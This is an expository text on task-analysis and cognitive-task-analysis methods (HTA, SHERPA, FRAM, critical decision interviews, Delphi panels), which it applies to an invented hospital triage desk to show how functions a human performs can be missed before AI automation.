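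However, errors of judgement are often correlated. A nurse who misunderstands a patient's complaint may also overlook the signs that would have corrected the mistake. Two operations whose errors have standard deviations of 1 contribute 2 to the variance if the errors are unrelated, but 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6 if their correlation is 0.8. Two operations that each look too small to pursue can therefore have a large effect together.

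For automation, the larger difficulty is that p depends on who does the work. Annett points out that an analyst may need far more detail to train novices than to assess how new equipment will affect experienced staff. An AI system is closer to the novice. A nurse almost never fails to notice that the person at the desk is struggling to breathe, so p is tiny and the analyst following the rule would stop. For a system that reads only the arrival form, p could be close to 1. If the plan is to replace the nurse, the analyst should estimate p for the replacement or, if nobody can, decide from c alone. For design work, Annett also mentions the option of stopping at a purely functional specification, before anybody has chosen the equipment.

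### SHERPA

SHERPA starts from a finished HTA. The analyst assigns each step at the bottom of the hierarchy to one of five types of behaviour, then works through a list of errors for that type and keeps those that are credible. For each credible error, the analyst records the likely consequences, possible improvements, and the conditions that make the error more or less likely, such as workload or a confusing screen (Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues, 2024, *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?*).

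The version they use has 24 error types. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Behaviour | Error types | Some of the errors | At the triage desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 9 | Mistimed; too little or too much; right action on wrong object; omitted | The nurse puts a wristband on the wrong patient |
| Checking | 5 | Omitted; incomplete; too early or too late | The nurse confirms a patient's name but not the date of birth |
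| Information retrieval | 4 | Not obtained; wrong information; incomplete; incorrectly interpreted | The nurse takes a dangerously slow pulse for a sign of fitness |
| Communication | 4 | Not communicated; wrong information; incomplete; unclear | The nurse reports chest pain but not that it has spread to the arm |
| Selection | 2 | Omitted; wrong selection | The nurse chooses "can wait" for a patient who can't |

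The taxonomy is detailed about actions. It distinguishes acting too fast from acting at the wrong moment, and moving something in the wrong direction from failing to line it up. It is much less detailed about judgement, most of which falls under "incorrectly interpreted" or "wrong selection".

The nurse might have failed the man with stomach pain in several ways. The nurse might have seen his colour and blamed the lighting, recognised that he was worse but ranked a patient with chest pain above him, or kept to a first impression of indigestion despite seeing him go quiet. An analyst could code all three as misinterpretation or wrong selection, but the first calls for a comparison with how the patient looked earlier, the second for an explicit rule about priorities, and the third for something that prompts a second look. The code alone won't lead the analyst to any of these designs. When Sujan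 and colleagues applied SHERPA to surgical patients, "incorrectly interpreted" covered steps as different as reading a warning score and deciding whether a patient could be stabilised.

SHERPA also treats each step as either succeeding or failing, which suits operating a valve better than making an assessment that is rough but good enough for now. The HTA it is based on represents trade-offs poorly. Sujan and colleagues give the example of a nurse who does not call a doctor about a high warning score because the score is normal for that patient. An analyst could write this exception into a plan, but a plan that included every such exception would be unreadable.

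SHERPA can still be useful for judgement tasks. "Check too late" is worth asking about almost anything a nurse does, and an experienced analyst can use the record of working conditions to investigate what the error codes miss. But the analyst asks such questions only about steps that are already in the HTA, and watching the waiting room may not be one of them.

### The cognitive walkthrough

Clayton Lewis, Peter Polson and their colleagues introduced the cognitive walkthrough in 1990 to test interfaces that people must use without training, such as cash machines. Evaluators start with a design, a task, a description of the intended users and the correct sequence of actions. They go through the actions in order and ask whether a newcomer would get each one right. Early versions used long forms, but a 1994 guide by Cathleen Wharton and colleagues reduced the questions to four, paraphrased in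 the left-hand column below.

An analyst who wants to know what a person notices, knows and decides needs different questions. The right-hand column gives one possible rewording.

| About an interface | About a judgement |
|---|---|
| Will the user be trying to achieve what this action achieves? | What were you trying to achieve at this point, and why that? |
| Will the user notice that the correct action is available? | What did you notice, and what else could you see or hear? |
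| Will the user connect the action with the result they want? | What did you know that made it important, and what else could it have meant? |
| After the action, will the user see that they are making progress? | What did you look for next, and what would have changed your mind? |

The analyst has to change more than the wording of the questions, because the original method depends on knowing the correct sequence of actions, as the designers of a cash machine do. No fixed rule settles a judgement task, so the analyst has to replace the sequence with a particular case that somebody dealt with, such as the evening when the man turned grey. The analyst also has to replace the screen with the nurse's surroundings, because the nurse's cues come from faces, noise and colleagues as well as from the computer.

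The person who answers the walkthrough questions also has to change. In interface testing, evaluators answer on behalf of an imagined user, which works tolerably well when that user is a newcomer and the evaluators can see everything the newcomer will see. An experienced nurse has to answer in person, preferably at the desk, because managers and software developers answering on the nurse's behalf would produce a detailed account of work-as-imagined.

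Finally, a walkthrough normally stops at each action, but some judgements don't lead to one. For most of the evening the nurse looks at the waiting room, decides that everybody is all right and does nothing. An analyst who stops only at actions will learn why the nurse got up once but miss the 40 times the nurse looked round before that. To find these judgements, the analyst can also stop at timed intervals and ask what the nurse was aware of at ten past eight, when nothing was happening.

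### FRAM

FRAM was first used to explain accidents and later to describe everyday work. Analysts usually build the model from interviews and observation, and many also compare these with the official procedures. They identify the functions, describe how each one's performance varies, examine how the functions affect one another, and propose ways to monitor and manage the variation. Hollnagel (2017) adds a step zero, in which the analyst states the model's purpose and the activity it covers.

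FRAM differs from a list because the analyst describes each function by six aspects, which are the ways it can connect to other functions. The table applies these aspects to an invented example, "to take a blood sample".

| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | A doctor's request |
| Output | What the function produces | A labelled sample |
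| Precondition | What must be true before it can start | The nurse has confirmed who the patient is |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up while it runs | Tubes, a needle, a working label printer |
| Control | What guides or regulates it | The hospital's sampling protocol |
| Time | When it must happen, or how long it may take | Before the four o'clock collection |

These connections help the analyst find missing functions. *How to Build a FRAM Model* states that every aspect in a complete model must relate to another function. If a function needs a confirmed identity and produces a labelled sample, other functions must produce the identity and use the sample. An aspect with no source points to a function the analyst hasn't listed, and an output that no other function uses points to either a missing function or wasted work. The FRAM Model Visualiser, a free program, helps analysts find these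 unconnected aspects.

An everyday resource can reveal an unexpected function. If a nurse needs a working label printer, somebody has to maintain it. *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare* (Sujan, Pickup and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of blood sampling at four Scottish hospitals whose recommendations included timely maintenance and repair of the printers.

They also report a gap in how two hospitals, one in Australia and one in the Netherlands, prepared heart and chest patients for surgery. Some patients who take blood thinners have to stop taking them a set number of days before the operation. In the FRAM model, the function "follow this instruction" had no input, because nothing prompted the patient on the right day. One department had recently rearranged its clinic so that patients could see every specialist in a single visit, but it still relied on patients to remember when to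 stop. Staff who discussed the model suggested an automatic text message.

The rule detects a missing function only if a function already on the list needs something from it or supplies something to it, and the analyst has written that connection down. *How to Build a FRAM Model* advises teams to describe only the aspects they agree are important, and suggests letting any member veto an aspect. This keeps the model manageable, but a veto can remove the one unconnected aspect that would have led to a missing function. FRAM also allows background functions, which supply something to the model and which nobody examines further, so a team can too easily invent one as the source of an awkward input.

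A FRAM model can pass the software's consistency check and still be incomplete. According to O'Reilly's *A FRAM primer*, the model should contain the functions that are "necessary and sufficient" to describe an activity. The software can test whether the functions in the model connect with one another, but not whether they are sufficient. Hollnagel blurs this difference in his 2017 outline when he writes that the software will indicate when the model is "finished (consistent)".

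### Gaps in the guidance on FRAM

In a 2022 paper, Sujan and colleagues, who use FRAM themselves, criticised how the method is documented and applied. They had noticed confusion at professional meetings about how to apply it, so one of them interviewed six experienced users, and the team then reviewed five of its own published studies. They conclude that the guidance "leaves gaps". People have modified the method so much that it is hard to speak of a single FRAM. The 2012 handbook is becoming dated, and for the last step it suggests little more than monitoring and controlling variability. The team acknowledges that its members had worked together before and so may agree more than a wider group of users would.

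Published accounts of FRAM divide the method into steps differently. *Introduction to FRAM*, on the method's website, lists the check for completeness and consistency as one of the four steps, while Sujan and colleagues do not list it separately. In his 2018 guide, Hollnagel advises against using FRAM without knowing the theory behind it and recommends a course or his book, but a hospital analyst with a deadline may not have time for either.

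Some of the gaps affect the list of functions directly. FRAM has no stopping rule equivalent to p × c, so its users have improvised. In the study of patients on blood thinners, the researchers interviewed 18 professionals, updating their model after each interview and stopping when three in a row had added no new functions. This is a reasonable way to decide when to stop interviewing, but if everybody takes the same function for granted, the interviews will end with that function still missing from the model.

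The models also grow quickly. A team studying neurosurgery at a hospital in southern Europe produced a model with 64 functions after two months and 320 person-hours of data collection. According to Sujan and colleagues, the model soon became overwhelming and the team needed a computer simulation to interpret it. A reviewer is unlikely to notice a missing function in a FRAM diagram that already shows 64 functions and all the lines between them.

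The team also distinguishes computational FRAM from reflexive FRAM. In computational FRAM, analysts try to describe the system objectively and should arrive at similar models. In reflexive FRAM, they interpret what people tell them, and their accounts can reasonably differ. The reflexive approach may suit analysts who want staff to talk about their work, but it is awkward for hazard analysis because if one analyst lists a function and another doesn't, somebody still has to find out whether a patient depends on it.

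### The triage desk, analysed twice

The invented emergency department can illustrate how the methods work on a judgement task. The analyst first turns the written procedure, which doesn't cover the wait itself, into an HTA.

- **0. See patients in order of urgency.** Plan: when a patient arrives, do 1, 2 and 3 in order. When a doctor is free, do 4.
- **1. Record the patient's complaint.**
- **2. Measure pulse, temperature and blood pressure.**
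- **3. Assign a level of urgency.** Plan: do 3.1. If the patient fits a category, do 3.2, otherwise do 3.3. Then do 3.4.
  - 3.1. Compare the complaint and measurements with the written categories.
  - 3.2. Take the level that the category gives.
  - 3.3. Ask a senior nurse for a level.
  - 3.4. Enter the level in the queue.
- **4. Call the waiting patient with the highest level.**

This is a respectable analysis, as the operations don't overlap and together they achieve the goal as the procedure defines it. SHERPA then identifies plausible errors, such as misinterpreting the complaint at 3.1 or calling the wrong patient at 4. The resulting requirements would cover the accuracy of the measurements, the choice of level and the order of the queue. An AI system could meet all of them and still leave the man with stomach pain in his chair, because the analysis doesn't cover what happens to a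 patient between 3.4 and 4.

For the second analysis, the analyst spends three evenings beside the desk and talks to several nurses and doctors. The analyst notes that the order of the queue changed four times when nobody new had arrived. When the analyst asks why, a doctor replies that the front desk tells them if somebody is getting worse. The analyst starts a FRAM model with four functions.

| Function | Input | Output | Other aspects |
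|---|---|---|---|
| To assess an arriving patient | A patient at the desk | Complaint and measurements | Resource: thermometer, finger clip |
| To assign a level of urgency | Complaint and measurements | Level of urgency | Control: written categories |
| To order the queue | Level of urgency; news that a waiting patient is worse | The next patient to call | None yet |
| To call a patient in | The next patient to call | A patient with a doctor | Precondition: a free doctor |

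Most of the entries can be traced to a function that produces them. The complaint and measurements come from the assessment, and the thermometer comes from the hospital's stores, which the analyst treats as a background function. But no function produces the information that a waiting patient has got worse. When the analyst asks where it comes from, the nurse points to the patients in the waiting area.

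The analyst adds a fifth function, "to reassess waiting patients". Its input is a waiting patient with a level of urgency, and its output is the news that previously had no source. The time aspect is that reassessment has to happen every few minutes. The resources are a clear view of the chairs and some of the nurse's attention, and the precondition is that the nurse knows how the patient looked before.

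These aspects need sources too. The nurse's idea of how the patient looked comes from the conversation on arrival, so the first function has a second output that no form records. If the hospital installs the AI system and asks a different nurse to watch the waiting room, that nurse will be able to see the patients but won't know how they looked on arrival.

Another problem is that arriving patients also need the nurse's attention. On a busy evening the nurse looks up less often, just when people are waiting longest. In FRAM, the analyst would record this as variation in one function that affects another. In SHERPA, the analyst would probably enter it as "workload" in the conditions column, if there were a step to put it next to.

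### What the method added and what the evenings added

The analyst changed both the method and the source material, so the comparison can't show which change led the FRAM analysis to include the reassessment that the HTA missed. To find out, the analyst also has to apply HTA to the source material used for FRAM, and FRAM to the material used for the HTA.

| | From the written procedure | From work-as-done |
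|---|---|---|
| **HTA** | Misses the reassessment, unless the goal covers harm to people who are waiting | Very likely finds it |
| **FRAM** | Probably misses it, because the four functions connect without it | Finds it, along with what it depends on |

An analyst using HTA who had spent the same three evenings at the desk would have seen the nurse get up and walk over to the man. The action has an obvious purpose, and the analyst could record it as a fifth operation, "check waiting patients", with a plan to carry it out alongside the others.

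An analyst with only the written procedure would probably have done no better with FRAM than with HTA. The procedure doesn't mention that patients get worse, so the analyst would have had no reason to write "news that a waiting patient is worse" as an input. Every remaining aspect would have had a source, and the software would have reported a consistent model. A thoughtful analyst might have added to "to call a patient in" the precondition that the level of urgency is still correct, and then discovered that nothing ensures it. FRAM's list of six aspects makes that thought somewhat more likely.

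A thoughtful analyst could also have found the missing function with HTA. Annett tells analysts to ask what might happen as well as what should happen, and to agree on the goal with everyone concerned before they start. If the nurses had been consulted, they might have objected that the goal is to keep people from coming to harm before they see a doctor. The four operations do nothing for a patient waiting in the queue, so they would have failed the check for exhaustiveness against that goal.

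The three evenings were therefore the main reason the reassessment was found. FRAM required an answer to a question raised by a doctor's passing remark, and then led the analyst to the nurse's memory of each patient and the competing demands on the nurse's attention. An analyst using HTA could have found both by carefully filling in the input and feedback for the new operation, but with less help from the method. Because the example is invented, it can show how such a difference arises but not how often.

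The study of patients on blood thinners offers some evidence about the effect of source material, because the researchers kept the method the same. They built one FRAM model from the guidelines and another from the interviews, and the two differed at both hospitals. The interviews revealed, among other things, that staff kept personal checklists and notebooks to catch mistakes. Colleagues often didn't know about them, so the protection could disappear when the person who kept them was away. The study doesn't show what HTA would have produced from the same interviews.

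Studies that change the method often change the sources too. The comparison of SHERPA and FRAM on surgical patients, for instance, drew on four experts for one method and 31 interviews plus workshops for the other. Another of the five FRAM studies, on why Scottish dentists so seldom apply fluoride varnish to children's teeth, acknowledges the same problem. Considerable effort went into interviewing 43 people, building a model with 33 functions and turning it into a toolkit, but the paper says that without a controlled trial it was unclear whether simply asking dentists what got in their way would have led to similar recommendations.

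## Interviews with experts and observation of their work

The triage analyst learned about the waiting room by sitting beside the desk for three evenings and asking a doctor why the queue kept changing. A different doctor might have given a less useful answer. Cognitive task analysis (CTA), a family of interview and observation methods for finding the knowledge and decisions behind skilled work, makes the analyst less dependent on luck in getting this information.

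Analysts need interviews and observation because some expert knowledge is never written down. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the city-centre buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. Her rule was valuable, but Hoffman doubts that any formal procedure would allow it.

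Hoffman still tells analysts to read the documents first, because asking an expert for basic definitions wastes their time. His one exception is that an analyst who wants to check the interviews against the standard operating procedures may do better to leave the procedures unread until that check.

### The critical decision method

In the critical decision method, an interviewer spends up to two hours on one challenging incident that the expert lived through. Militello (2026) explains in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* that experts find it easier to describe what they noticed and thought when they recall a real event. The interviewer goes through the incident several times and asks different questions in each pass, or "sweep".

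In the first sweep, the expert chooses an incident and recounts it. The interviewer asks for a case in which experience made a difference, because experts tend to answer a general question such as "What do you do at the desk?" by describing the written procedure. The triage nurse might choose the evening when the man with stomach pain turned grey. Militello reports that new interviewers find it particularly hard to get a suitable incident from the expert.

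In the second sweep, the interviewer and the nurse build a timeline. The interviewer writes down the events in order, reads them back, and asks for corrections and additions. Gaps in the timeline are useful because the interviewer can ask about them. If the man sat down at 7.40 and the nurse walked over at 8.25, the interviewer can ask what made the nurse look up. According to Militello, interviewers often struggle to finish the timeline before moving on to detailed questions, and sometimes end up with a jumbled account.

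The third sweep goes back along the timeline and examines each judgement. The questions below paraphrase some of Hoffman's, and the answers are invented.

| Question | The nurse's answer | Function it points to |
|---|---|---|
| What information did you use, and where did you get it? | He had stopped talking to his wife, and his colour had changed | To notice that a waiting patient has changed |
| How did this case compare with typical ones? | People with indigestion usually fidget, but he was sitting very still | To check whether a patient still fits the first impression |
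| Did you look at any guidance, and how did you know whether to trust it? | The category said he could wait, but it went by how he was when he came in | To decide whether an earlier urgency level still holds |

In the fourth sweep, the interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as what would have changed if the man had gone quiet but kept his colour, or if every cubicle had been full, and what a newly qualified nurse might have done. The answers help to separate the cues that mattered from those that happened to be present. They can also reveal functions that nobody needed that evening, such as getting a doctor to examine a patient in the waiting room when there is nowhere else to put him.

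This sweep is probably the most useful to a hazard analyst, because an AI system will meet many variations of the incident and not the incident itself. It also produces the weakest evidence, because the nurse is predicting what they would do instead of remembering what happened, as in the first three sweeps, and people can be wrong about what they would do.

Some evidence suggests that people's accounts of incidents are stable. Militello cites a 1987 study by Taynor and colleagues in which people described the same incidents in the same way three and five months after the first interview. This is reassuring for an analyst who can interview each person only once, but it doesn't show that the accounts were accurate, because people may repeat a story they have already told.

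The choice of incident also creates a bias, because people remember the evening when something nearly went wrong but seldom tell stories about a function they perform without trouble 40 times a shift. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* addresses this problem in an interview study of anaesthesia during surgery. The researchers showed experts scenarios of busy but normal situations, such as putting in a breathing tube, instead of asking them to recall a critical incident. Charts with the scenarios showed which tasks were under way at each moment. The researchers had sensibly built the scenarios from their own earlier observations, but anything they had overlooked would be missing from the charts too.

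### Cues that training materials left out

The best-known use of the critical decision method to uncover unwritten knowledge is Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's 1993 study of nurses in neonatal intensive care. The researchers set out to turn what the nurses called intuition into concrete signs that others could look for. Militello, summarising this and two related reports from the same group, writes that a separate sample of nurses judged the findings accurate, useful and specific. The findings also included aspects of nursing expertise missing from existing training materials.

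This is evidence that interviews can add real items to a list drawn from documents. The nurses' approval could confirm that colleagues look for a certain sign, but not that the sign predicts illness. Somebody would have to check that against what happened to the babies. A cue missing from training materials may also already be well known to researchers.

In a later project at a children's hospital in Cincinnati, Militello trained a team of clinicians and behavioural researchers to interview 14 doctors (four interns, four senior residents and six experienced faculty) about patients with sepsis. The doctors described 23 incidents. At least two analysts separately extracted the cues from each account, then met to agree on them.

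One of the cues was capillary refill, the time colour takes to return to the skin after someone presses it. The doctors assessed it in different ways, so the team separately listed what they looked at and felt for. An analyst who listed only "to check capillary refill" would have treated several judgements as one measurement, and a designer might then have specified a single sensor. Several accounts also began early in the illness, with subtle signs and a slow decline, whereas training had usually started with patients already acutely ill.

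The hospital built training simulations from these accounts, packing a mannequin's hands and feet in ice to reproduce cold limbs. The team tested 18 doctors, who recognised sepsis in 19 of 54 simulations. Experienced doctors' odds of recognising it were 2.6 times those of novices, which Militello takes as evidence that experienced doctors were more likely to do so. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the data are also compatible with no difference or with the novices doing better.

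### Applied cognitive task analysis

These interviews take practice to do well, and the US Navy wanted a method its instructors could use. Militello led a two-and-a-half-year project to produce a simpler set of tools, applied cognitive task analysis, which she and Robert Hutton published in 1998. An analyst can use its three tools together or separately.

- In the task diagram, the expert divides the job into three to six steps and says which of them need difficult thinking. This takes 20 minutes or less.
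- In the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for short examples of different kinds of skill, such as improvising or spotting that something is wrong, instead of one long incident.
- In the simulation interview, the expert works through a scenario that the interviewer supplies, then answers questions about the judgements, the cues and the mistakes a less experienced person might make.

A triage nurse asked for a task diagram would probably name greeting, measuring, assigning a level and calling patients in. The nurse might not think of watching the waiting room as a step, still less as a difficult one. The knowledge audit is more likely to reveal it. In Hoffman's version, the analyst asks whether the expert's own judgement has ever differed from what the data or the equipment indicated. An analyst could ask almost the same question of anyone whose work is about to be automated, because the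 answer describes a case that the new system might get wrong.

The simulation interview does not require finding an incident, but what it reveals depends on what the scenario's writer includes. If the scenario consists of one patient and an arrival form, questioning will not reveal how the other patients in the room affect the expert's judgement.

To evaluate the tools, Militello recruited psychology graduate students who had never done a cognitive task analysis. Twelve interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. After a six-hour workshop on the tools, students collected information that specialists in the field and cognitive psychologists rated as relevant, accurate and mainly about thinking. The tools' developers ran the evaluation, which could have biased it, but the raters did not know which group each student belonged to. However, the raters saw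 only what the students had found, so the ratings did not account for what they had missed.

### Thinking aloud

All of these interviews except the simulation interview rely on memory of past work. In a think-aloud protocol, the expert says what they are thinking while they do the task, and the analyst records this and codes the transcript. The method comes from laboratory psychology. It can capture ideas that the expert considered and dropped, which people tend to leave out when they describe the task afterwards.

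Thinking aloud is hard to use where the judgement involves other people. A triage nurse can't wonder aloud in front of a patient whether he is having a heart attack, and can't talk to the analyst and the patient at the same time. Recognition can also be so quick that the nurse can report only the conclusion. Recorded or simulated cases let the nurse think aloud without a patient present, but the analyst loses whatever the recording or simulation leaves out.

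These obstacles may help explain why clinical researchers use think-aloud exercises less than interviews. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 80 studies of how qualified clinicians make decisions. Ten of the studies collected data through think-aloud exercises and 73 through interviews.

### Field observation

An observer can record actions and surroundings that people don't think to mention, but has to ask why people act as they do. Graham, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Applying cognitive task analysis to health services research*, therefore recommend observing first and interviewing afterwards. They developed this approach while studying how staff at six US veterans' hospitals discharge patients after surgery. By watching, they learned who took part, what suggested a patient was ready to leave and what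 caused delays, and used this to decide whom to interview and what to ask. Observing first also disturbs a busy ward less.

Graham and colleagues also advise researchers to draft the tables and diagrams for their results before collecting data, and to revise them as they go. This keeps a study focused, but for an analyst looking for missing functions, it carries the same risk as borrowing headings from a theory.

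Fackler, Watts and colleagues (2009), in *Critical care physician cognitive task analysis*, combined interviews with observation in two intensive care units. Four researchers without medical training spent two days in each unit. They logged 70 person-hours of observation, much of it on doctors' morning rounds, and interviewed 14 staff, 12 of them doctors, for between one and a half and two hours each. They adapted the critical decision method so that the interviews started from events they had just watched, so they had their own notes to compare with each person's account.

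The researchers grouped their findings into five kinds of mental activity: recognising patterns, managing uncertainty, switching between long-term and short-term thinking, coordinating the team, and creating and passing on stories. On rounds, senior doctors would ask junior ones, "What's the patient's story?" They meant an account that connected the history, the test results and the patient's progress, so that the team could predict what would come next and notice when something didn't fit. Junior doctors often presented a long list of problems and data instead.

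A patient's story was spread across several records, which might include the nursing notes, the electronic chart and a consultant's note on paper, and often no one person knew all of it. Doctors and nurses acknowledged that care suffered when parts of the story were lost, for instance at a change of shift. An analyst could write the function as "to maintain a connected account of the patient". An AI system that read only the electronic chart would miss some of the inputs, and it would be wrong to list one doctor as the function's performer.

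Staff in the units could also be unsure who performed a function. One nurse said that doctors sometimes told her to use her discretion about sedation and then, when she did, told her to give no more. An analyst who interviewed only the doctors or only the nurse might have recorded a clear division of responsibility that did not exist.

Some of the five categories are more convincing as discoveries than others. Managing uncertainty was on the interviewers' list of topics, so its appearance in the results is unsurprising. The list included the broader topic of sensemaking but not stories, a word the staff used themselves. The researchers called their study exploratory, and four days in two teaching hospitals would not justify a stronger description.

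### One operation, three professions

Fackler and colleagues interviewed mostly doctors because they wanted to know how doctors think. An analyst listing the functions in a team's work can't so easily interview mostly one profession. In *Dissecting Cardiac Surgery* (2021), Dias, Zenati and colleagues studied coronary bypass surgery by interviewing three surgeons, three anaesthesiologists and three perfusionists, who run the machine that does the work of the heart and lungs during the operation.

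The researchers filmed one operation from start to finish with two cameras. An earlier hierarchical task analysis had divided the operation into 14 steps and 65 substeps, and the researchers cut the film into one clip per step. Each expert watched the clips alone with an interviewer. After every clip, the interviewer asked which decisions and critical communications the step involved, what could go wrong, how the expert would prevent or solve it, and how mentally demanding the step was on a scale from 1 to 100.

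The nine interviews produced 16 hours of recordings and a list of 137 cognitive processes: 33 decisions, 23 communications, 43 pitfalls and 38 strategies. Some of these processes concern the links between professions. One pitfall is turning off the ventilator too early or too late as the heart-lung machine takes over. The matching strategy is to leave the ventilator on until the perfusionist announces "full flow". A colleague therefore relies on the announcement, and a designer who automated the perfusionist's machine without knowing this might remove it.

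The experts' ratings of mental demand varied with their role. Surgeons rated sewing the new vessels in place as the most mentally demanding step, while anaesthesiologists and perfusionists rated it low to moderate. Only the anaesthesiologists found putting the patient to sleep demanding. An analyst who asked only surgeons where the difficult thinking took place could have overlooked part of the anaesthesiologists' work.

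Harari, Dias and colleagues, in *Misalignment of Cognitive Processes within Cardiac Surgery Teams*, later used the same interviews to measure how far the professions' accounts diverged. For each step, they scored the difference in how many times two professions mentioned a cognitive process. Surgeons and anaesthesiologists differed most on clamping the aorta and stopping the heart, with a score of 12, and on sewing the vessels, with a score of 10. The researchers suggest that communication may need to improve at these points. They may be right, but the scores would look much the same if the professions had divided the work sensibly and each had talked about its own part.

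The number 137 needs similar care because the researchers kept every item that anyone mentioned. Some items came from only one of the nine experts, while all nine named the decision about when to disconnect the heart-lung machine. The researchers also counted the safety checklist before anaesthesia twice, once as a communication and once as a strategy. A stricter rule would have given a shorter list, but keeping every item is better for hazard analysis, because an item that only one person mentions may be a function that only one person performs. The analyst can check it before deciding whether to keep it.

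Experience may account for some of the differences between roles. The anaesthesiologists had worked for an average of 9.3 years since their cardiac training, compared with 19 for the perfusionists and 23.7 for the surgeons. All nine came from one hospital, and the study included no nurses, which Dias and colleagues list as a limitation.

A German study of vertebroplasty, an operation on the spine, suggests how much the absence of nurses might matter. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* reports interviews with five surgeons, four nurses and four anaesthetists, along with observations of ten operations. The researchers divided the operation into six steps, with 21 substeps for surgeons, 20 for nurses and 22 for anaesthetists. Without the nurses, 20 of the 63 substeps would have been missing, although some substeps may describe the same moment from the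 viewpoints of different staff.

### One case, many experts

When each expert recalls a different incident, an analyst can't tell whether their accounts differ because of the experts or the incidents. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation* (Militello, Salwei and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that removed this uncertainty by having 102 anaesthesiologists work through the same four realistic simulated emergencies and then explain their decisions in interviews.

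A conference abstract by Weinger, Anders and colleagues (2023), *Cognitive interviews*, gives the timetable of what appears to be the same project. The emergencies were low blood pressure after an operation, chest pain before one, breathlessness after one, and agitation on waking from the anaesthetic. An interviewer without clinical training questioned each doctor for 40 minutes immediately after each scenario, and the doctors got no feedback until the end of the day. They therefore had less time to forget what had happened and could not adjust their accounts to fit an instructor's comments.

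The scale of the study caused problems. If all 102 doctors gave four interviews of 40 minutes, the researchers had 272 hours of interviews to analyse. The interviewers worked at several sites and came from different backgrounds, so the team standardised the questions, trained everybody to use them and analysed the results in stages. Militello and colleagues also had to overcome social norms that hindered good interviews. An interviewer who is not a doctor might, for example, hesitate to press an experienced doctor for details.

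The team first analysed 64 transcripts in two ways. When they divided the accounts into parts, they found that the doctors' decision processes varied with the challenges of each emergency. When they read each account as a whole, they found that doctors interpreted and managed the same case differently. The second result is a concern for an analyst who has interviewed one excellent expert, because an equally qualified expert might have described a different set of functions for the same patient.

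In a survey of 42 participants reported in *Meeting Abstracts for the Society for Simulation in Europe 2023*, all agreed that they had felt safe enough to be candid, and 97.7% agreed that the interviewers had helped them reflect on their decisions. These results are encouraging, but a doctor who did not feel safe might not have admitted it on the form. It is also easier to talk frankly about a simulated patient than about a real one who came to harm.

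### Asking a group

When several experts give different accounts, an analyst must either combine them alone or ask the experts to do so together. The three common ways to organise a group each guard against some errors but make others more likely.

| Arrangement | How it works | What it guards against | What it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus panel | Experts meet, discuss a draft list and agree on a final one | One person's mistake or odd habit entering the list unchallenged | Junior members defer to senior ones, and the panel drops items that only one member recognises |
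| Delphi rounds | Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of all the answers, and revise their own over several rounds | Deference to rank, because nobody knows who wrote what | Members drift towards the majority, and the organiser's wording limits what they can say |
| Separate lists before discussion | Each expert writes a list alone, then the group pools the lists and discusses them | The first speaker setting the agenda, and quiet members keeping items to themselves | The same function appears under several names, and discussion can still bring back deference |

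Suppose the hospital convenes a panel on triage, with a senior consultant, the department's manager, two day nurses and the night nurse who watches the waiting room. The consultant says early on that doctors watch the waiting patients. The day nurses have never seen this go wrong, and the night nurse doesn't want to contradict the consultant, so the panel agrees that doctors perform the function. The function is no longer omitted from the analysis, but it is now misidentified as the doctors' work, and the entry has the backing of all five members.

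Anonymous rounds would have let the night nurse disagree safely. But if the other four had scored "nurse watches the waiting room" as unimportant, the item might not have reached the level of agreement the organiser required. Delphi studies often aim for consensus, which suits a clinical guideline better than a list of functions. Whether a function exists is a question of fact, and the only person who works nights may know the answer when the majority doesn't.

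Having each expert list the functions separately suits the analyst's purpose best, provided that the group keeps every item until somebody has checked it. The group can then use the meeting to merge duplicates and ask people what they meant. To further limit the influence of senior members, the analyst can collect the lists in advance and read them out without names. None of these arrangements reveals a function that every member takes for granted.

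Clinical researchers have seldom used groups for this kind of work. Of the 80 studies that Swaby and colleagues reviewed, five used focus groups, two used consensus exercises and one used the Delphi method. The vertebroplasty team put its findings to a panel of experts after the interviews and observations, so the panel at least had more to work from than its members' memories.

### How clinical researchers use these methods

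The review also found that almost all of the 80 studies used interviews, but only 27 included observation. Just over half combined data sources. In about half, researchers asked clinicians about the past, so the results describe work-as-disclosed and leave out whatever the clinicians had forgotten or never noticed.

Most of the studies had purposes other than hazard analysis. Thirty-five aimed mainly to understand how experts handle a particular clinical situation, and 14 to develop training. Seven investigated whether a support tool was warranted, and four set out to identify or reduce errors. Swaby and colleagues classed the events as routine in 64 studies, challenging in 13 and rare or anomalous in three. A hazard analyst can learn much about ordinary work from this literature but will find little about the unusual cases where unwritten functions tend to matter most.

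It is harder to say how well the researchers carried out and reported their work, because Swaby and colleagues set out to describe the methods and did not assess the studies for bias. Their search suggests that the field is poorly labelled. They screened 100 of the 29,380 articles that MEDLINE indexes under the most relevant subject heading and found no cognitive task analysis among them, so they had to search for the methods by name. They also counted any qualified clinician as an expert. An analyst who borrows a published list therefore needs to check whom the researchers interviewed, what they observed and how they decided what to keep.

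### Estimating what everybody missed

Field studies can show that interviews and observation add functions to a list, but not how many functions are still missing, because nobody has a complete list to compare with the result. Counting the discoveries doesn't help, since a study that finds 137 items may have missed five or 500.

One might hope to estimate the gap from the overlap between two lists, as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some and then catching a second sample. Suppose that one nurse lists 20 functions and another lists 15, and that 10 appear on both. The first nurse named 10 of the second nurse's 15, or two thirds. If that share holds for all functions, the 20 on the first list are two thirds of the total, which gives

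20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two lists together contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different functions, so about five would be missing.

The calculation assumes that the second nurse is no more likely to name a function the first has named than any other function. This assumption fails with tacit knowledge, because some functions come easily to mind and appear on both lists, while others occur to nobody. If the job included ten more functions that neither nurse would think to mention, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 30. The true total would be at least 35, because the nurses have already named 25.

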